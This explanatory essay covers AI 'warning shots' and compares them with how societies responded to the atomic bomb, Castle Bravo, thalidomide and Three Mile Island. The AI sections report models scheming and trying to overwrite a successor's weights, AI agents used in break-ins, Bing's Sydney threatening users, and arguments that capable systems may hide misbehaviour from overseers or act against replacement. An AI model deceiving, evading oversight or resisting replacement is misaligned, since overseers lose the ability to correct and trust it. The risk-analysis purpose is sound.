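# AI warning shots: harmless demonstrations, disasters and job losses, and whether societies heed them

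## What a warning shot is, and the three kinds

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event that gives evidence of a larger danger while people can still prevent it. The phrase comes from soldiers and sailors, who fire a first round wide of an approaching vehicle or ship to make it stop. The larger danger is usually that someone will use a very capable AI system to do enormous harm, for instance by building a biological weapon, or that a system will pursue goals its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. The worst of these dangers are called existential risks because they could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Nobody could learn from an event of that size afterwards, so people place much of their hope in smaller events coming first.

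Writers disagree about how much harm the term implies. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more worried about the next one. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot. If soldiers at a checkpoint kill the people in a car, the shots that killed them were not warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the term for any public display of misalignment short of an existential one. Some people would count an event only if it convinces more than half of those who had dismissed the danger. COVID-19 would probably not qualify as a warning about pandemics under that definition. Because it excludes ignored warnings, it also makes it true by definition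 that societies heed warning shots. The wider sense (evidence, plus time to act on it) covers both harmful and harmless events, whether or not societies respond.

A harmless demonstration is a test, experiment or controlled release that shows a dangerous capability without injuring anyone. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

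The second kind is a disaster that an AI system causes or enables. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to break into nine Mexican government agencies and expose large amounts of private data. This is a relatively mild example. The case most people have in mind is a terrorist releasing a pathogen that an AI system helped to design.

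The third kind is labour upheaval, meaning job or wage losses large and fast enough to disrupt whole occupations or regions. Mechanical looms did this to hand weavers, and AI might leave most new graduates unemployed or underemployed. This kind fits the definition least well, because lost jobs are good evidence that AI can replace workers, and may therefore cause more job losses, but much weaker evidence that anyone will lose control of an AI system. Lost jobs could still produce the political will to restrain AI, as the 2026 post *Warning shots* argues.

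Real events do not always fit neatly into one category. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was somewhere between a disaster and a near miss, which is an unplanned event that could have caused great harm but did not. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in its public account of what its agents did, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, headed its August newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet".

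### Attention, action and heeding

We can infer little about what a company or its critics will do from the fact that they use the same words for an event. Events draw attention, such as news coverage, hearings, alarm and jokes, more easily than they prompt action, and the action can still address the wrong problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, a major undertaking that had little to do with the danger the attacks had revealed. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the case to show how officials who already have a plan can use a shock to carry it out.

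A society heeds a warning when it makes a binding or costly change aimed at that danger. NASA did so after a fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967 killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Its engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon did so.

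If Anyone Builds It adds that heeding a warning requires understanding the system well enough to find the fault, as NASA understood its rocket after the fire. When an AI model does something nobody asked for, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what produced it. Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. Retraining costs money, but even the people doing it often can't tell whether it addresses the danger or only the symptom.

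### Eight conditions for a warning to work

In 2026 a group of writers who favour halting development of more capable general AI published a checklist on the online forum LessWrong. They argue that an event will lead to effective restraint only if it meets eight conditions.

- Likely. The event has to occur, so it must at least be plausible on present knowledge.
- Timely. It has to come before the chance of an effective preventive response has gone.
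- Visceral. It has to make an impression. Much discussion stops here, and the writers' main complaint is that horror is not sufficient.
- Sudden. The event, or its impact, has to fall within a short period, so that people experience a moment together. Otherwise they get used to each step as it comes.
- Unexpected. People revise their beliefs when they see something they had not predicted. The event probably has to lie well outside what they thought plausible, or they will write it off as a fluke.
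- Attributed to AI. The public has to judge that AI, and not something else, caused it.
- Productive of backlash. It has to make people hostile to further AI development. If it makes them want more AI as a defence, it works the wrong way.
- Met by a ready response. Someone well placed has to be holding a worked-out, legitimate policy, and it helps if people have already tried the easier measures and seen them fail.

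Political scientists use two related terms. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that moves an issue up the public agenda. A policy window is a short period when a law can pass because a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

The writers then grade several possible disasters as pass, uncertain or fail on each condition except the eighth, which depends little on the event itself. A pandemic made with AI help does well on some conditions, since it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The first big problem is attributing it to AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with a model, but the company running the model may not have kept them or may prefer to hide them. A careful attacker would also split the work among several accounts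 or choose a model that nobody monitors. Timeliness is doubtful too, because a severe pandemic could exhaust governments without slowing AI developers much. AI would also probably help fight the disease, which would make a backlash less likely.

Military uses of AI make worse warning shots. The US armed forces' Maven Smart System, which uses AI to process sensor data and speed up targeting, dates from 2017 and now has an estimated 80,000 users, but its work is secret and it has improved gradually. Armed robots are visceral enough to alarm people, but when drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and again in 2024, the outrage stayed regional and faded. If police robots did cause a scandal, people might blame the manufacturer or the police department rather than the AI developers. Armies at war have an incentive to use more robots, which Ukraine's General Staff credits with cutting casualties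 by up to 30 percent. Better software that let one drone beat ten might startle defence officials, but they would presumably then want to use it.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure look more likely, and they fairly easily count as visceral events when they cut off a service that people need. Even so, the 2015 attack that left about 230,000 Ukrainians without power for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic is, because the speed of the work can reveal that an AI agent did it, or the model's provider may report the misuse. They are less likely to surprise people, since experts have predicted them for years. Any hostility to AI would most likely turn into demand for AI-based defence, at least until the defence visibly failed.

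So every candidate has trouble meeting the backlash condition, and the writers conclude that there may quite plausibly never be a warning shot that draws an adequate response. These are the judgements of people who already wanted action without waiting for one. Two of the conditions deserve some suspicion. The writers say AI need not have caused the event as long as people believe it did, so a misattributed event could pass the test without being evidence of anything. The backlash condition assumes that restraint is the right response. Somebody who thinks the answer to engineered pandemics is better ventilation and faster vaccines would drop that condition and grade the same events higher.

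The paper leaves two of the three kinds, job losses and alarming demonstrations, to be graded in later work. Their weaknesses seem to differ. Job losses would anger people but might happen too gradually for any one moment to stand out, whereas a demonstration can be sudden and still fail to move most people because nobody got hurt.

### Whether an event is a warning at all

The checklist starts with an event that everyone can see and covers how they will respond. Gwern thinks the difficulty begins earlier, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police but could do neither. Some people saw a machine making threats. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, saw a bug to patch, and a large part of the internet treated it as a running joke and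 set it to music. A year and a half later, people were getting similar personas out of newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, but by then few considered this news.

Gwern argues that early failures will tend to look incompetent or even adorable, because the systems will be too weak to do the harm they attempt. A small child who coldly threatens to kill you is funny because nearly all children grow up into normal adults. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI models. The sceptic who waits for a warning shot is therefore caught in a circle, since he will believe in the risk when he sees an event that convinces him of it. Near misses are ambiguous in the same way, because one person takes them as proof of danger and another as proof of safety.

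A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Suppose Ana and Ben both give some danger a 5% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 19. A laboratory then reports that a model tried to escape from its server. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the danger is real than if it is not. Ana thinks the report five times likelier if the danger is real. Her odds become 5 to 19, or about 21%. Ben thinks the test was contrived and the model was probably playing a role, so that much the same report would have appeared either way. He uses a ratio of 1.2, and his odds become 1.2 to 19, or about 6%.

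Both did the sum correctly, but the same event was a warning shot for Ana and a slightly odd piece of news for Ben. More reports may not bring them to agree. After a second report of equal weight, Ana is at 57% and Ben at 7%. Ben would need nine such reports to reach the probability Ana reached after one, and only if he treats each as fresh evidence, which seems unlikely because he has decided that these tests are theatre. *If Anyone Builds It* criticises this reaction to real laboratory results, in which people object that the escape attempts were rare, the scenarios artificial, and the model perhaps only role-playing.

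A partial solution is to have people state their ratio before the event. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues came close to this in a study of people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to move to 1% if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which implies a ratio of about 10. They expected to move only to 0.25%, a ratio of 2.5, after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. These are guesses about their own future reactions, and the second figure may be low because they expected governments to respond forcefully and so reduce the risk. Still, the results count against the assumption that deaths always persuade people more than tests do. The study also limits Gwern's objection, which applies much less to people who have written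 down what a warning would look like than to people who only say they are waiting for one.

### No fire alarm, and fewer warnings later

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people might not act even if they all privately agreed about the evidence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student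 looked to the others, who were also trying to look calm.

People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. Yudkowsky argues that the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because each sign will be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Insiders are also poor guides to timing. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, a panel of AI experts mostly agreed that AGI was distant. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would manage within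 two years. After a silence, two of them answered.

His claim is narrower than people sometimes think. It is about signs that AGI is close, whereas a warning shot is evidence of danger, and he grants that such signs may appear. The claim also seems too absolute. One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, which suggests that a society could build an alarm by agreeing on a response to some chosen signal and rehearsing it. Nobody had done that in 2017, but that doesn't make it impossible.

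The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2021, gives early warnings more credit. He uses "warning shot" for cases in which fairly weak systems seek power in ways their developers did not intend, for example by lying or breaking out of a contained environment, and people catch and correct them. Such cases would be tangible evidence about how well current training methods work, and he would rather they came early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time. He doubts that they will be enough. Developers may fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that get caught. Some actors will continue anyway, because they think the risk is lower or want the profit. Carlsmith finds the comparison with climate change sobering, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

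His most troubling point is that warnings may grow rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has made them safer. A more capable system can better predict which attempts its overseers would notice, so it makes fewer clumsy ones. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives some reasons to expect a longer run of visible failures than early writers did. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a misaligned model that expects to be replaced might act before it is ready. Abilities are also uneven, and a system that is brilliant at one part of a plan may misjudge another. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a disaster people survive to learn from will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, so there is a good chance it will not lead to measures against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It allows that politicians who were already prepared might use a minor catastrophe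 to push through a ban. Nobody knows how long the visible failures will last. But if Carlsmith is right, a drop in reported incidents would look the same whether developers had solved the problem or the systems had become good at hiding it. A clean test of a system that capable has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should not reassure Ana or Ben much.

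## The refused demonstration of the atomic bomb, and what followed

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago asked the United States government to warn the world about the atomic bomb by exploding one where it would hurt nobody. The government refused. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build the bomb, and the committee's chairman was James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate in physics. The officials and advisers who turned the scientists down left a record of their reasons. Within fourteen months the United States had bombed two cities and held a public test, so some of those reasons can be checked against events.

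### What the Chicago scientists proposed

In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues worried mainly about the years after the war. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because an enemy could destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Apart from scattering the country's cities and factories, the only defence they could think of was an international agreement with real inspection. They thought that other governments would also want an agreement, and that the obstacle was a lack of trust.

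The way the world first learned about the bomb therefore mattered a lot, because a country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon banned. The committee suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the countries allied against Germany and Japan. It did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the allies and the American public approved.

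The Franck Report also argued that even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake if international control looked unlikely. It predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after, and that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. It would therefore be better to leave them guessing whether a bomb could work at all. A demonstration shows competitors that a technology is possible, which is one reason a warning may not slow a race. The forecast of three or four years was good. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

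### Why the government refused

Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had already suggested to the committee on May 31 that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Members discussed the idea and, according to the Department of Energy's official history *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, objected that the bomb might fail to explode, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon might lose its shock value.

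Stimson passed the Chicago report to the committee's Scientific Panel of Lawrence, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel replied on June 16, five days after the date on the report. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. They also disclaimed special competence in political or military problems, although their advice helped settle one. On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its plan to bomb Japan without warning.

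The panel had answered a different question from the one Franck's committee raised. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel replaced an audience of allied governments with the government of Japan. This changed the demonstration's purpose from building trust after the war to ending the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the panel nor the Interim Committee seriously considered the Chicago group's recommendations on international control. So nobody near the president seems to have judged whether a demonstration would have served its original purpose.

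Several of the objections apply only in wartime. Prisoners, anti-aircraft fire, lost surprise and a shortage of bombs matter if you may soon have to use the weapon on the people watching. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that "we had no bombs to waste". That overstates the shortage a bit, since a third bomb would have been ready around the middle of August and the invasion of Japan was not due until November. A demonstration would have meant a delay of something like a week or two, which still mattered because the war was killing thousands of people a week. Stimson's article also needs some caution as evidence, because the Truman administration arranged it to calm public doubts about the bombings, as History News Network recounts, and several officials edited the draft.

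Stimson argued that a warning followed by a dud would have been worse than no warning. The New Mexico test could not prove that a bomb dropped from a plane would go off at the right height. Anyone who stages a live demonstration runs a similar risk, because a failure makes the danger look smaller than it is. In peacetime, though, they can rehearse in private and try again.

The most broadly applicable objection is that the audience would not be impressed. Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that he had not expected much from setting off a bomb like "a firecracker over a desert" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Von Hippel and Yoshida worked through what people in Tokyo might have seen. A night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay would have done no damage on land, so there would have been nothing to inspect the next day. Its light would have peaked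 after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of its peak brightness by about 8 seconds, so few officials would have happened to be looking. Bombing a forest within 50 kilometres of the city would have worked better, because it would have left a burned and flattened area 3 kilometres across.

Even after Hiroshima was destroyed, Japanese military leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb, and the army advised civilians that white cloth would protect them from the flash. Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack on Japanese-occupied Manchuria, and von Hippel and Yoshida tend to agree with him, while Richard Frank gives more weight to the bombs. If Hasegawa is right, demonstrating the bomb on a forest seems unlikely to have ended the war. That would not count against Franck's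 plan, which needed only to impress governments already on America's side.

Compton had a harsher version of the same objection. When he forwarded the Chicago report to Stimson, he warned that unless the bomb was used militarily, and so killed people, it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required national sacrifices. Many of his colleagues disagreed. In July he had the Chicago scientists polled, and 150 of about 250 answered, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Some 37% wanted an experimental demonstration, either with Japanese representatives present or in place of any military use. Another 46% chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, which could mean anything from bombing an empty field to bombing a naval base. Only 15% wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective.

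### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the failed plan for control

The bombings of August 6 and 9, 1945, came close to testing Compton's view. They killed well over 100,000 people. They were visceral, sudden and, for nearly everyone, unexpected, and the president announced the cause within a day. But they did not make Americans hostile to the weapon. About two weeks later, just after Japan's surrender, Gallup found that 85% approved of the bombings and 10% disapproved.

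Governments did respond quickly. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946) proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, while the United States disclosed what it knew in stages. *Restricted Data* (2013), a history blog, notes that this approach depended on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to ban and destroy the bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet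 Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

This looks like what Franck and colleagues predicted, but it does not prove them right, because the two governments had reasons besides Hiroshima to distrust each other. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the Chicago report, doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

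Congress meanwhile passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission, but it also contained a severe secrecy rule, added in committee, that was meant to preserve the American monopoly. The Chicago scientists had said that trying to preserve the monopoly would gain only a few years.

The best argument for Compton's position is that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Truman told his cabinet on August 10, 1945, that he had halted further atomic attacks because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Von Hippel and Yoshida concede that a demonstration might not have created so strong a taboo. The argument is serious, but deterrence also explains part of the record, and the taboo restrained the use of the weapons much more than their production.

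### Bikini: a demonstration with an audience

In July 1946 the US Army and Navy exploded two bombs among a fleet of more than 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Truman had postponed the first test from May because of the talks at the United Nations. The tests were the first time anyone had shown the bomb to an invited audience. Scores of journalists attended, as did members of Congress and two observers from each of eleven countries on the UN commission, according to the National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified records.

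Air force leaders were claiming that the bomb had made navies obsolete, and the Navy wanted to find out how its ships would fare, hoping they would do well. It did not intend the tests as a warning. The tests also harmed people. The Navy moved 167 islanders off the atoll, and they never got their home back. Sailors who tried to scrub the target ships took in radiation that nobody measured properly.

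The first bomb, on July 1, missed its aiming point by several thousand feet and sank five ships. Reporters 20 miles away felt no shock wave and treated it as a virtual dud. But a few weeks later, a secret evaluation for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that radiation would have killed everyone aboard ships within a mile. Fewer journalists stayed to watch the second bomb, which exploded underwater on July 25. It threw up a million tons of water and coated the fleet in radioactive spray. Four days later inspectors still could not safely spend any useful time near the centre. All the pigs left on the ships as test animals died within a month.

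So the press mostly saw the less alarming test, and the worst effects of both were invisible. The public learned the rest slowly. Stafford Warren, who had run radiation safety at Bikini, gave speeches about it afterwards. Time's *Atomic Age Lesson* reported one in which he said that two bombs in the water beside the Statue of Liberty could empty Manhattan for 50 to 100 years.

Foreign observers were more suspicious than frightened. Simon Peter Alexandrov, who ran uranium supply for the Soviet bomb project, told an American scientist that the test was meant "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were not afraid, though he would probably have said so even if they were. *Operation Crossroads* collects newspaper stories in which a Soviet commentator called the tests a stimulus to an arms race and summed up their political meaning as "atomic diplomacy", and the French paper *L'Aube* asked whether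 American censorship was hiding a secret or a failure. The Joint Chiefs' evaluators, who understood the results best, recommended in their final report that the United States keep its nuclear superiority and that Congress let the president wage preventive war on countries acquiring the bomb. The government kept that report secret until 1975.

Social scientists saw Bikini as a rare chance to measure opinion before and after a demonstration. Leonard Cottrell, a sociologist, chaired a group that planned national surveys for June and August 1946. Each round combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people explained their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported both sets of findings, and *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) was a book devoted to them.

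The demonstration changed little. Eberhart (1947) reported that many people were surprised the bombs had not sunk more ships, but still believed that the atomic bomb was unlike any other weapon. By August, 98% of adults had heard of it. Half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter said they were. Only about one in seven of the unworried argued that there was no real threat, so ignorance of the danger does not explain their lack of worry. The rest said that worrying was useless, that they were busy, or that it was the government's job.

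People also knew facts that they did not use when judging policy. Only 2% thought other countries would never be able to make the bomb, and 5% thought it would take them ten years or a long time. Yet most of those who opposed handing the "secret" to the United Nations had just said that other countries would soon have it anyway. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before any other country had the bomb, while a quarter thought no defence was possible.

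These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a demonstration will rouse the public, but everyone had already heard about Hiroshima. The surveys measured the effect of a rather disappointing test on people who knew the bomb had destroyed two cities. A first demonstration in a desert in 1945 might have affected the public differently. Other news between June and August, including the argument over the Baruch Plan, may also have changed opinions, so even the small change is hard to attribute to Bikini.

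### Fallout, Cuba and the treaty of 1963

An accident did create a mass movement. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly two and a half times what its designers had predicted and about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

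Because of fallout, the tests personally affected people outside the two superpowers. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt within about a month, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. Even so, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took more than four and a half years to stop testing, in November 1958, and they did so without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

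In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The effects of this near miss came faster than those of Castle Bravo. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". It was a modest remedy for the delays during the crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours. On August 5 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty came a little over nine months after the crisis and nearly nine and a half years after Castle Bravo.

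The proposal behind the treaty predated the crisis. In August 1962, two months before the missiles became public, the United States and Britain offered a ban on tests everywhere except underground, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Most likely, years of protest over fallout produced the proposal, and the fright over Cuba created a political opportunity to adopt it.

Much of the evidence suggests that governments dealt with the harm people could see and left the larger danger of nuclear war alone. Fallout from new tests dropped sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although France and China did not join, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme to win over the military and the Senate, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand devices underground.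 The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

Some historians would object that this understates what the treaty did. Marc Trachtenberg treats it as part of a wider settlement in which the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped threatening West Berlin. On his account, the treaty did address a danger of nuclear war, since the conflict over Germany was probably the most likely cause of one in Europe. Lawrence Wittner thinks the protest movement not only helped bring cleaner air but also made governments more reluctant to use nuclear weapons or to build them without limit. Neither argument shows that the stockpiles shrank, but Trachtenberg's in particular makes it hard to say that the treaty dealt only with fallout.

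The ban may also have left out underground tests because they were harder to verify. The two sides had tried for years to agree on a ban that included them, but failed largely over inspections. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. Cheating in the atmosphere was easy to catch without inspectors, because the radioactive dust that alarmed parents also drifted across borders. We can't tell from this one case whether governments dealt with fallout because voters could see it or because rival governments could detect it.

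The treaty's effect on public attention is clearer. Paul Boyer, a historian of American attitudes to the bomb, writes that public concern about nuclear weapons began a long slump in 1963. Testing continued underground at a high rate, but most Americans paid little attention to it for about the next 15 years.

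## Thalidomide and Three Mile Island, two accidents that changed the rules

The test ban came more than nine years after the Castle Bravo accident, but two other accidents changed American rules much faster. In October 1962 President Kennedy signed a strict new drug law, less than three months after most of the country first heard of thalidomide, the sedative that prompted it. Within weeks of a reactor partly melting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, regulators and power companies began changing how nuclear plants were run. Both sets of changes were binding and costly, and they mostly addressed the danger, so both warnings count as heeded.

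### Thalidomide and a bill that was going nowhere

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s. It was an effective sedative that also relieved morning sickness, so many pregnant women took it. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By then doctors had linked it to a normally rare birth defect in which a baby's hands grow directly from the shoulders and the feet from the hips. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, by the usual estimate.

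The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Since 1938, manufacturers had needed to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it 60 days after filing if the FDA did not object, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*.

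Kelsey kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She did not yet know about the birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and she asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. The company never produced any, and in March 1962 it withdrew the application.

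Her caution didn't protect everyone, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational use" with little more than a label. Richardson-Merrell had sent out more than 2.5 million tablets. About 1,200 doctors gave them to some 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. The FDA found 17 American cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

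Meanwhile, a drug bill sponsored by Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, was losing momentum. It was mainly about prices and the industry's market power, though it would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the bill lacked support in the Senate. To revive it, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Morton Mintz's story in the *Washington Post* ran under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market".

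German newspapers had already reported the danger eight months earlier, and Helen Taussig, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins, had investigated in Germany and warned American doctors that spring. But Mintz's readers learned how close the drug had come to being sold in American pharmacies, and that one official had blocked it. In an unusually clear case of a policy window, Congress then rewrote the bill, dropped most of its provisions on prices, and passed it.

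The scandal led to new rules on testing. Companies now had to satisfy the FDA before they tried a new drug on people, and doctors generally had to get the patients' consent. The agency also had to actively approve each drug, so a company could no longer just wait out the 60 days. These rules addressed what had gone wrong. The best-known part of the law, which required proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. The 1938 safety rule did stop it, but only because the application went to a stubborn reviewer.

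### What failed at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to relieve it. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped through it as steam, but instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed.

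No gauge at Three Mile Island showed how much water covered the reactor's core. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was so high that they feared the system was too full. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. No one saw that rubble and an empty space had replaced the top of the core until 1982, when engineers lowered a small camera into the reactor.

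Very little radiation escaped the thick building around the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. A person at the edge of the site could have received less than 100 millirem at most.

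President Carter appointed an independent inquiry two weeks after the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, turned such doses into deaths. One of its projections was an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among everyone living within 50 miles. The chance of exactly *k* deaths then follows the Poisson formula,

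P(k) = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^k / k!

which gives about a 50% chance of no deaths, 35% of one and 12% of two. Some 325,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, give or take 1,000, so nobody could ever detect the extra deaths statistically. The commission concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997. They reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that the accident had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. The earlier study's researchers called Wing's paper tendentious. Evelyn Talbott's team at the University of Pittsburgh later followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found no consistent effect on deaths through 1998. Talbott's study seems the better guide because it covers enough time for slow-developing cancers to appear.

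### What regulators and power companies changed

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the basic problems were "people-related". Engineers had studied huge, fast accidents, such as a large pipe breaking, which equipment has to control automatically. They had done much less work on small failures that develop slowly and depend on what operators do. Training was shallow, and the written procedures were confusing. The commission made 44 recommendations, and the White House staff and federal agencies endorsed 38 of them. It took no position on whether the country should have nuclear power, and a proposal that it call for a halt to new construction permits narrowly failed.

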